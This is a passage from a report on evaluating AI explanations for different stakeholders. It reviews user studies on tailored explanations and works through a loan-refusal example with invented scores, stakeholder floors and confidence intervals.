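Some researchers have proposed tailoring explanations to the individual. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tested whether individual traits matter. They recruited 149 people online to check comments that an AI system had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten most important words in each comment. They recorded participants' age, gender, experience with AI and scores on five personality traits, and measured their actual and perceived understanding.

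Only age and openness, a personality trait, were related to actual understanding. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that researchers should question the pursuit of finely personalised explanations. Their result is a good reason not to write separate letters for men and women, or for people who have and haven't used AI. It is weaker evidence against writing separately for officers and applicants, because everyone in the study did the same task with the same kind of explanation. The link with age doesn't show that older applicants need their own letter, since a clearer letter might help readers of every age.

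### Language models that rewrite explanations for each reader

Writing a separate explanation for each audience used to take a lot of time. A language model can do it in seconds, so it is now more important to know whether these explanations serve their audiences better than one explanation for everyone.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, a system that explains predictions of diabetes and stroke to patients, clinicians and data scientists. It starts from a fixed record containing the prediction, the patient's data and the SHAP values. One language-model agent plans the explanation for a particular audience, another writes it, and a third checks it against the record and can send it back at most twice.

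The researchers had three other language models rank 14 explanations of each case for each audience. On a scale where 0 is the average, XstrAI's patient version scored +6.27 for patients and −4.88 for data scientists. The crossed design is meant to detect reversals like this. But the judges were language models estimating what each audience would want, much like the simulated roles in XAI-Arena. The judges disagreed widely about the best explanation for clinicians. For data scientists, they preferred explanations from a single language model simply told to write for that audience.

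Five clinicians, five data scientists and five lay people in the role of patients also rated the explanations. On a five-point scale, clinicians rated the usefulness of their explanations 4.3, data scientists 3.6 and lay people 3.5. Each person saw only the version for their own group and might have rated another version just as highly, so these ratings cannot show whether tailoring helped.

The judges also matched every XstrAI explanation to its intended audience, but the patient version would still be difficult for many patients to read. By a standard readability formula, it required about 12 years of schooling, compared with 17 for the clinician version.

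People were worse than the language models at telling who an explanation was for. In *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026), a system called COMPASS explained work plans for teams of robots and people on a building site and a farm. It wrote for AI experts, domain experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. Five computer scientists read 72 of these explanations and tried to identify the intended audience. They were right for 49.8 percent of the construction explanations and 62.4 percent of the farm ones. Guessing among the three audiences would be right 33 percent of the time.

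The computer scientists recognised 90 percent of the farm explanations for AI experts but only 23 percent of those for non-experts. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that terms such as "Pareto optimality" made the texts seem technical regardless of audience. The test was also harder than the one XstrAI's judges faced. Those judges saw one explanation for each audience and had to sort the three, while the computer scientists classified explanations in every combination of audience, length, tone and format, so some explanations for non-experts were long and formal. Recognition is also a limited test, because a plain explanation could help non-experts even if readers couldn't tell it was written for them.

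### When people get the explanation they asked for

Vázquez and colleagues also asked 32 people to rate an explanation's level of detail, tone and format. Each person then chose their preferred detail, tone and format, received a new explanation and rated it. The table counts the changes in ratings for the construction plan, with three ratings per person.

| Group | Ratings that rose | Unchanged | Ratings that fell |
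|---|---|---|---|
| 15 AI experts | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| 13 non-experts | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 domain experts | 3 | 2 | 7 |

The AI experts were clearly happier with the explanations they had requested. The non-experts were only slightly happier, and the domain experts were less happy, although there were only four of them, too few to say much about domain experts in general. A bank that lets applicants choose the style of their letter should therefore check whether they like the result.

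Almost all of the domain experts nevertheless said that the second explanation helped them understand the plan better. It may have helped simply because they had already read one explanation of the same plan, and no group read a second explanation that ignored their choices. To separate the effect of following readers' choices from the effect of reading a second explanation, an evaluator could give half of the readers the style they chose and the other half a different style.

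Ratings of helpfulness can also hide differences between groups. *ExPerT* (2026) reports that people at different levels of expertise gave a language model's help similar ratings, between 5.8 and 6.4 out of 7, but those with less expertise reported more mental effort and frustration. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes a pilot in which an assistant adapted to the user's expertise during a test. People felt more successful and less pressed for time, and they found the assistant more helpful. These benefits are worthwhile, but they don't show that people answered more questions correctly.

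People can like an explanation and still make worse decisions with it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises user studies in which non-experts found explanations based on rules or examples persuasive, and often relied more on the AI's predictions after seeing them, even when the predictions were wrong. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar mismatch between opinions and decisions in their experiment with photographs of meals.

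Some newer experiments do measure what people get right. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tests conversational guidance for people who read more into an explanation than it supports, and scores how accurately they understand it. Its sample of 316 participants is large for this field, but only six reported extensive knowledge of credit applications and 11 reported extensive knowledge of AI. Even a study of this size could not reliably compare experts with beginners unless it deliberately recruited experts.

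None of these experiments gives several real audiences each other's explanations and then measures how well each audience does its own job. The case for giving developers and applicants different content therefore still rests mainly on reasoning about their tasks. That reasoning is often strong. For example, an applicant clearly can't act on a chart of 400 other people's files. The case for presenting the same content in a different tone to each group is much weaker, and language models have made this kind of tailoring easy. A bank should start with one clear explanation and add a second only when a group cannot do its task with the first.

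### Talking down to people

To tailor an explanation, the bank has to guess what the reader knows, and some guesses will be wrong. COMPASS describes its non-expert to the language model as someone with minimal technical knowledge who needs analogies and simple terms. A bank that used this description for every applicant would apply it to a retired accountant as well as to a teenager seeking a first loan. Professionals can find simplification irritating too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies* notes that domain experts want brief, practical answers from conversational systems, without explanations of concepts in their own field. Some of the professionals interviewed for the Stakeholder Playbook made similar complaints about vendors.

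The evaluator has to ask readers whether the letter seemed written for someone who knows less than they do, and check the answers separately for people with financial experience. A comprehension test won't detect this problem, because an accountant can get full marks on a letter that explains what interest is. The bank can reduce the risk by putting the main reasons first and the definitions in a section that readers can skip.

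### Withholding information

XstrAI's patient version left out the patient's own measurements to make the text easier to read and less alarming, while the versions for clinicians and data scientists reported them almost perfectly. But a bank that did the same would have hidden the $0 income it had wrongly recorded for the self-employed applicant.

The patient version also moved factors that a patient could change, such as body mass index, up the list by an average of 0.62 places, and moved others, such as age, down by 0.31. This order is sensible for a list of things to work on, but misleading if the reader thinks the first factor mattered most. A bank can avoid the problem by putting "what counted most" and "what you could change" under separate headings.

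COMPASS adapts explanations to the reader's mental state as well as their expertise. In one scenario, an AI expert logs in after a long day, and the system predicts low attention and replaces a detailed explanation with short bullet points. For a loan officer, this could remove detail when the officer is most likely to make a mistake. The evaluator should check whether officers still catch planted errors with the shorter version, and whether they can tell that the system has left something out.

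Readers of any version should be able to ask for the full one. If the bank refuses to provide it, the evaluator should ask whether the bank simplified the letter for the applicant's benefit or its own.

### Accounts that contradict one another

Separate versions can also differ in accuracy. Musicco and colleagues used a language model to check whether each explanation correctly described a factor as raising or lowering the predicted risk. XstrAI's versions for clinicians and data scientists scored 1.0, the maximum, but its patient version scored about 0.70. Some of the gap may come from vague wording that the checker couldn't interpret. However, patient explanations from the simpler single-instruction systems scored 0.99 on the same check, so XstrAI's patient version had probably lost or distorted some information.

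In the researchers' example, a draft for one patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for predicting a stroke, although both had lowered the model's estimate. XstrAI's checking agent detected the error and sent the draft back. Otherwise, the patient and the clinician would have received opposite accounts of the same prediction.

A bank's letter to an applicant might list income first because it is easier to change, while the officer's screen lists debt first because it affected the decision more. Each order is defensible, but an applicant who sees both may suspect the bank of hiding the real reason. The evaluator can look for such conflicts in three steps.

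1. Keep one record of each decision, with the data, the weights and the threshold, and generate every version from it.
2. Compare each version with the record, and then with the other versions. They may include different facts, but they must not disagree about a value, about whether a factor helped or hurt, or about which factor counted most.
3. Have an officer and an applicant discuss a practice refusal, each using only their own version, and note every point at which they disagree about what happened.

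## Reaching a verdict when stakeholders need different things

A bank that tests its explanations on several audiences may find that different explanations work best for different audiences. Applicants may do best with a short letter that the validator finds useless. The bank still has to decide what to send to whom, and the evaluator has to judge whether that is good enough. That judgment can depend on how the results are combined and who chose the method.

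### Where needs collide

Conflicts over length are the easiest to settle. The applicant wants a few reasons and the validator wants every input, but a short version can come first, followed by the full account. Some information also suits many readers. *XAI in the Financial Sector* (van den Berg and Kuiper, 2020) lists ten kinds of information about a consumer-lending model and marks which of 13 roles would most likely need each. Ten roles are marked as needing to know what data was used to train and test the model, while only five are marked as needing the reasons for a particular outcome. This suggests that one good account of the training data could serve most roles, but the table comes from a literature study and discussions with people in finance, so a bank should check it with its own staff and customers.

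Openness is harder, because some facts should not reach everyone. *A Co-design Study for Multi-stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2023) points out that a fact can be relevant to a recommendation and still have to be kept from one of the readers. For example, a loan officer may be allowed to look at five similar past borrowers when the applicant is not. The bank can leave those borrowers out of the applicant's letter if the applicant can still do what they need to do. Otherwise, someone independent has to see what the bank withheld, as EU law already requires when a company claims a trade secret.

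Companies also withhold information to stop people from gaming a model. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed staff at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. One bank used a model with about ten inputs to rate mortgages, and showed its middle-office employees the result as a traffic-light colour. It gave them little detail about how the model worked, in case they gamed it. But an employee who sees only a red light cannot tell when the model has counted a debt that the customer has repaid.

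Partnership on AI's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), a workshop summary, adds that what a company calls gaming is often the response an explanation is meant to produce. The evaluator can ask whether a change would make the applicant more likely to repay. Paying off a debt usually would, but moving it to an account outside the model's data would not. The bank can recommend paying off the debt without publicizing the option of moving it.

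Rearranging the page won't settle the disagreement between the manager and the auditor. The manager paid for the model and wants officers to use its score, while the auditor wants people to notice where the score is wrong. An explanation that persuades officers to follow the score more often will please the manager but may hide the errors the auditor is looking for. However, the bank loses money when officers follow wrong scores, so the manager has no good reason to want that. The evaluator can therefore hold both of them to the standard of appropriate reliance. If the manager still objects to an explanation because it makes officers doubt wrong scores, the evaluator should record the objection but give it no weight.

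### What candidates, recruiters and companies wanted

Recruitment is a good place to study these conflicts because three parties read explanations of the same match. A high salary may be a good reason for a candidate to consider a job, but it doesn't help the company assess the candidate, since anyone it hired would get the same salary.

Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev interviewed two candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives for about an hour each. They showed everyone three kinds of explanation: a text, a bar chart of the factors that mattered most, and a graph that linked the candidate to the vacancy through past jobs and skills. Participants also suggested improvements to the explanations.

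- Candidates wanted a short text with the salary, the travel distance and the minimum requirements at the top.
- Recruiters also wanted text, partly because it gave them arguments for persuading both sides.
- Company representatives found the text laborious and preferred a simplified graph. The researchers put this down to experience with charts, not knowledge of AI.

Nobody thought much of the bar chart on its own, though participants could imagine a better one supporting the text or the graph.

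People in the same role also disagreed. One recruiter wanted plenty to talk about on the phone, while the other thought three paragraphs of three sentences would be enough. Two people per group are too few to show which recruiter was typical. An evaluator should look at the spread within each group as well as its average.

The recruiters' wish for persuasive arguments also deserves some suspicion. A recruiter's job is to make matches, but a candidate considering a position also needs to hear the reasons against it, so a text that suits the recruiter could serve the candidate badly.

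In a larger test, *Creating Healthy Friction*, the same researchers (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024) asked ten people from each group to choose the best of five recommended jobs or candidates. Each person chose once with real explanations and once with explanations in which the researchers had randomised the importance of each factor. The table gives the averages for choices, scored from 0 to 3, and ratings, from 1 to 10.

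| Group | Choice: random | Choice: real | Usefulness: random | Usefulness: real | Trust: random | Trust: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1.10 | 0.90 | 7.30 | 7.55 | 7.02 | 7.39 |
| Companies | 1.10 | 0.80 | 6.80 | 7.05 | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| Recruiters | 1.80 | 1.40 | 5.85 | 6.45 | 5.35 | 5.55 |

In all three groups, people rated the real explanations slightly higher but made slightly worse choices with them. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study does not show that real explanations do harm. Still, a manager looking only at the trust ratings would have been mildly encouraged, while an auditor looking at the choices would have wanted another test.

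The comparison was also weak. The random explanations contained the same facts as the real ones and differed only in their weights, which readers of the text hardly noticed. Participants saw the same five options both times, and only seven of the 30 changed their choice. The "right" answers came from records of past matches. Schellingerhout (2024), in *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, cautions that recruiters often supply the right answers in this field by hand, so these answers are not objective truths.

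Participants mostly picked facts out of the explanations and weighed them for themselves. Schellingerhout and colleagues conclude that designers should list the strengths and weaknesses of each match instead of trying to persuade people that a recommendation is right. They have not yet tested such a list, but it is a promising way to reduce the conflict between recruiter and candidate, because both would see the reasons for and against a match.

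### Four groups judge a hiring system

The Dagstuhl seminar proposed a way for several stakeholders to judge one system. In the example Stumpf and colleagues report, an AI system screens job applications to decide who gets an interview. The groups that judge whether it is fair are applicants, hiring managers, "watchdogs" such as a union or the company's ethics department, and optionally the job-centre staff who help people apply.

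The seminar participants expected the system's confidence in its prediction to be useful to everyone. Feature attributions would help hiring managers and watchdogs see whether the system relied on protected characteristics. Counterfactuals would show applicants, and perhaps job-centre staff, what to change. A comparison with the system's "ideal" applicant might reveal that the system favours an undesirable profile.

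Each participant would see one of six versions of the screen and then, from the viewpoint of their role, fill in a questionnaire about how fair the system seemed, how satisfied they were with the explanation, how much they trusted the system and whether they had understood it. The evaluator would check faithfulness, stability and coverage by computer. Finding participants would be the hard part, because people paid to take part online can play an applicant more easily than a hiring manager.

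This is a proposal, and the seminar had no results to report. Perceived fairness would be a risky main measure, since a polished explanation can make a biased system seem fair. An evaluator could fix this by giving half of each group a version of the system with a planted bias, such as marking people down for career breaks. A good explanation should lead people to rate that version less fair.

Applicants would also get counterfactuals, which can hide discrimination, as they did in the earlier letter to a woman who was refused. Applicants need the same information as the watchdogs to judge fairness.

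The design also does not specify what happens if hiring managers judge the system fair and applicants judge it unfair. Stumpf and colleagues note that affected people usually take no part in audits, because they either do not realise a system has treated them badly or lack the means to object. If the evaluator averaged the four groups' verdicts, applicants' views would get only a quarter of the weight, even though applicants are the only group subject to the system's decisions.

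### Four ways to combine the results

The loan case shows how much the choice of rule matters. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** The bank tests two kinds of explanation for its refusals, an attribution list and a counterfactual. Applicants and officers see the explanation for a single refusal, while validators and developers see the explanations for 300. Each score is the share of a group that completed that group's task.

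| Group | Task | Attribution list | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Name a change that would get them approved | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Officers | Find an error planted in the file | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Validators | Identify a type of applicant the model handles badly | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Developers | Trace a planted fault to its source | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| **Average** | | **0.75** | **0.65** |

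**Taking the average** favors the list by 0.75 to 0.65, although more than half of the applicants who receive it cannot name a change that would get them a loan. The average hides this because the staff's results are good. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) reports that evaluators of recommender systems also typically average their measures over all users. It defines a multi-stakeholder evaluation as one that reports the quality for each group as well as the overall figure. In the loan case, even the overall figure means little because it combines four tasks of different difficulty.

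The bank could give applicants more weight and divide the rest equally among the three staff groups. The list scores higher until the applicants' share reaches 40 percent, and the counterfactual scores higher above that. At 50 percent, the counterfactual scores 0.72 and the list 0.65. But whatever the weights, the bank still lets down one of the groups. If it chooses the counterfactual, half of the validators cannot do their job, and a fault they miss could affect thousands of applicants.

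The bank can set a floor for each stakeholder group, which is a minimum score that an explanation must reach in that group however well it does in the others. With a floor of 0.60, the list fails because it scores too low among applicants, and the counterfactual fails because it scores too low among validators and developers. Neither explanation will do for everybody. An average can't reveal this, because it ranks one option first even when every option is bad.

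A drawback of floors is that one group can block an explanation that works well for all the others. Floors can differ between groups, and should depend on how much harm a failure does and how well people manage without an explanation.

The bank could give applicants the counterfactual and staff the list. The scores would then be 0.85, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, with every group above the floor, but the bank would have to maintain two explanations and keep them consistent. It should first test a single page with the counterfactual above the list, which might pass for every group. If it chooses separate versions, officers should also see the applicant's letter, because they will have to answer questions about it.

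As with criteria, the evaluator applies the minimums first and uses weights only to choose between options that pass. If one explanation passes for every group, the bank can use it for everyone. If none does, the bank tries separate explanations for different groups. If no option passes, the verdict is a fail, even if the bank has to keep using its least bad letter while it writes a better one.

### Who sets the weights and floors

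Some of the minimums come from outside the bank. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) includes among a recommender system's stakeholders outside bodies that never use it, such as the agencies that police discrimination in hiring. Their requirements can be legally binding, so a bank cannot trade a legal duty to applicants for its officers' convenience, whatever weight it gives each group's needs.

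The law does not set many of the floors, and a bank that sets them itself can decide the result. If it sets the applicants' floor at 0.40, the list passes. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people a year. With the list, 5,500 of them cannot name a change that would reverse the refusal, compared with 1,500 with the counterfactual. The lower floor therefore leaves 4,000 more people a year without a usable answer. They also lose a reason to complain, because the bank can report that its explanation met the floor for every group.

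The bank can get the same result less visibly by making the applicants' task easier. If applicants only have to repeat the main reason for the refusal, the list might score 0.90. Whoever sets the floor should therefore also approve the task.

Providers can also misjudge what others need. Kuiper and colleagues asked bank staff and supervisors which of ten kinds of information mattered to supervisors. The supervisors said all ten did, in each of three uses of AI. For consumer credit, one bank agreed about all ten, but another agreed about only six. The second bank thought supervisors did not need to know the reasons for a particular outcome or how accurate the system was. The study covered only 21 employees, and Kuiper and colleagues suggest that the bank staff may have known less about the relevant law than the supervisors did, which would still be a reason not to let the bank decide alone.

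The people whom a failure would harm, or someone who represents them, should set the minimum acceptable score. For applicants, a small panel of people the bank has refused could set it with a debt adviser. For the validator's task, the bank's internal audit team could set it. The evaluator writes down the minimum scores before anyone sees a result. The bank can explain what a higher minimum would cost and argue that it is unachievable, and the evaluator records the bank's argument next to the score.

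Burke and colleagues cite research on fairness in industry which found that practitioners have little freedom to consult stakeholders widely, even when they think it would be worthwhile. But a small consultation is enough to set a floor. An evaluator can spend an afternoon with five refused applicants, show them the draft letter and ask, "If 100 people got this letter, how many would have to be able to use it before you called it acceptable?" Their answers will vary, and the evaluator will have to choose a number, but it will be easier to defend than one the bank picked for itself.

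Van den Berg and Kuiper warn that a company can shape an explanation to please a stakeholder, and that one type of user should not do all the judging. Even if applicants like a letter, it still has to pass the computer check for faithfulness.

### How certain the scores are

Each score comes from a sample, so the true figure may be higher or lower. For a score *p* from *n* people, the usual 95 percent interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The applicants scored 0.45 with the list. If 100 applicants were tested, the interval is about 0.35 to 0.55, which is entirely below the floor of 0.60, so the list fails. If the bank had tested only 40, the interval would be about 0.30 to 0.60. Because that interval just reaches the floor, the bank would have to test more people before it could call the result a fail.

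A result should count as a pass only if the whole interval is above the floor. The table applies this rule to the loan case, again with invented numbers. The rows for staff use the Wilson method, a version of the formula that is more reliable for small groups.

| Group and explanation | People tested | Score | 95% interval | Floor of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants, list | 100 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | Fail |
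| Applicants, counterfactual | 100 | 0.85 | 0.78 to 0.92 | Pass |
| Officers, list | 40 | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.90 | Pass |
| Validators, list | 20 | 0.85 | 0.64 to 0.95 | Pass |
| Validators, counterfactual | 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | Undecided |
| Developers, list | 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.97 | Pass |
| Developers, counterfactual | 20 | 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.74 | Undecided |

With so few validators and developers, the bank cannot be sure that the counterfactual doesn't work for them, but it doesn't need to find out, because the list clearly works for both groups. The officers' result is less secure than it looks. If only 20 officers had taken part, the same score of 0.80 would have had an interval of about 0.58 to 0.92, and the bank would have needed to test more officers.

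When a score is close to the floor, showing which side it falls on takes many participants, which is expensive. If applicants had scored 0.55 with the list, the bank would have needed about 380 of them to bring the top of the interval down to the 0.60 floor. The bank would probably do better to spend the money on improving the letter.

### Checking the two explanations together

Separate explanations pass only if they agree, but two correct explanations can seem to conflict. In the earlier two-input example, the applicant's estimated risk is 24 percent. The officer's list attributes 9 points of that to debt and 5 to credit history. The applicant's letter is based on running the model without the debt, which lowers the estimate by 12 points, to 12 percent.

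An officer who subtracts 9 from 24 will tell her that clearing the debt would bring her risk down to 15 percent. The correct figure is 12 percent, because clearing the debt removes the whole joint effect of debt and credit history, which SHAP divides between the two inputs. The mistake does no harm here, since both figures are below the bank's limit of 20 percent. If the limit were 14 percent, the officer would wrongly tell her that clearing the debt was not enough, contradicting the result in her letter. The officer's screen should therefore show the result given in her letter, with a warning that an input's share is not the amount by which the risk would fall without it.

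The evaluator also has to ask who chose the counterfactual. This applicant could get below 20 percent either by clearing the debt, which would bring her to 12 percent, or by building a longer credit history, which would bring her to 16. If the bank also sells loans for paying off other debts, it gains when its letters mention only debt. It would be fair for the bank to commit to a rule before it sees any cases, such as naming the change that most applicants could make soonest.

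The applicants' score of 0.85 applies only to the rule the bank used to choose counterfactuals during the test. If the bank later changes that rule, it has to test the letters again. The score also covers only the task of finding a change that works.

The loan case therefore gets a conditional pass. The bank can send applicants the counterfactual to help them reapply and give its staff the list, as long as the two agree and the rule for choosing counterfactuals stays the same. Whether applicants can use the letter to contest a refusal is still untested.

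### A one-page record

A verdict also goes out of date. Partnership on AI points out that explanations change how people behave, which will very likely change the data the system was meant to model. If thousands of applicants pay off small debts on the advice in their letters, debt may become a poorer sign of who will repay. The bank will retrain its model, and the old advice may stop working. The evaluator should therefore set a date for the next test and list the events that would bring it forward.

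The record below covers one seeker and one purpose, so the loan case needs at least four records, plus a fifth for applicants who want to contest a refusal. The last column uses the invented results to show how an evaluator might fill in the record for applicants who want to reapply.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Who produced the explanation, who chose it, and what they would lose if it revealed a fault | The bank's data team, using a rule fixed before the test. A fault could lead to complaints and compensation. |
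| Seeker | Who wants the explanation, what they already know, and whom they can ask | Refused applicants, most with no training in credit or AI. They can phone a loan officer. |
| Purpose | A person, an action and a result | The applicant chooses a change that gets the next application approved. |
| Use case | The domain, decision, stakes, time and data | Personal loans, refused above an estimated risk of 20 percent. Applicants read the letter at home. |
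| Criteria | The minimum standards, then the other qualities in order | Minimums: faithfulness and privacy. Then actionability, comprehensibility and translucence. |
| Measures | The task, and how the evaluator checks the answer | The applicant names a change, and the evaluator runs the model with it. |
| Floor | The number, who set it and when | 0.60, set by five refused applicants and a debt adviser before the test. |
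| Result | The score, the number of people, the interval, the verdict and anything untested | 0.85 from 100 applicants (0.78 to 0.92). Pass, provided it agrees with the officers' list. Not tested for contesting a refusal. |
| When to test again | A date, and the events that would bring it forward | In 12 months, or as soon as the bank changes the model, the limit, the letter or the rule for choosing counterfactuals. |
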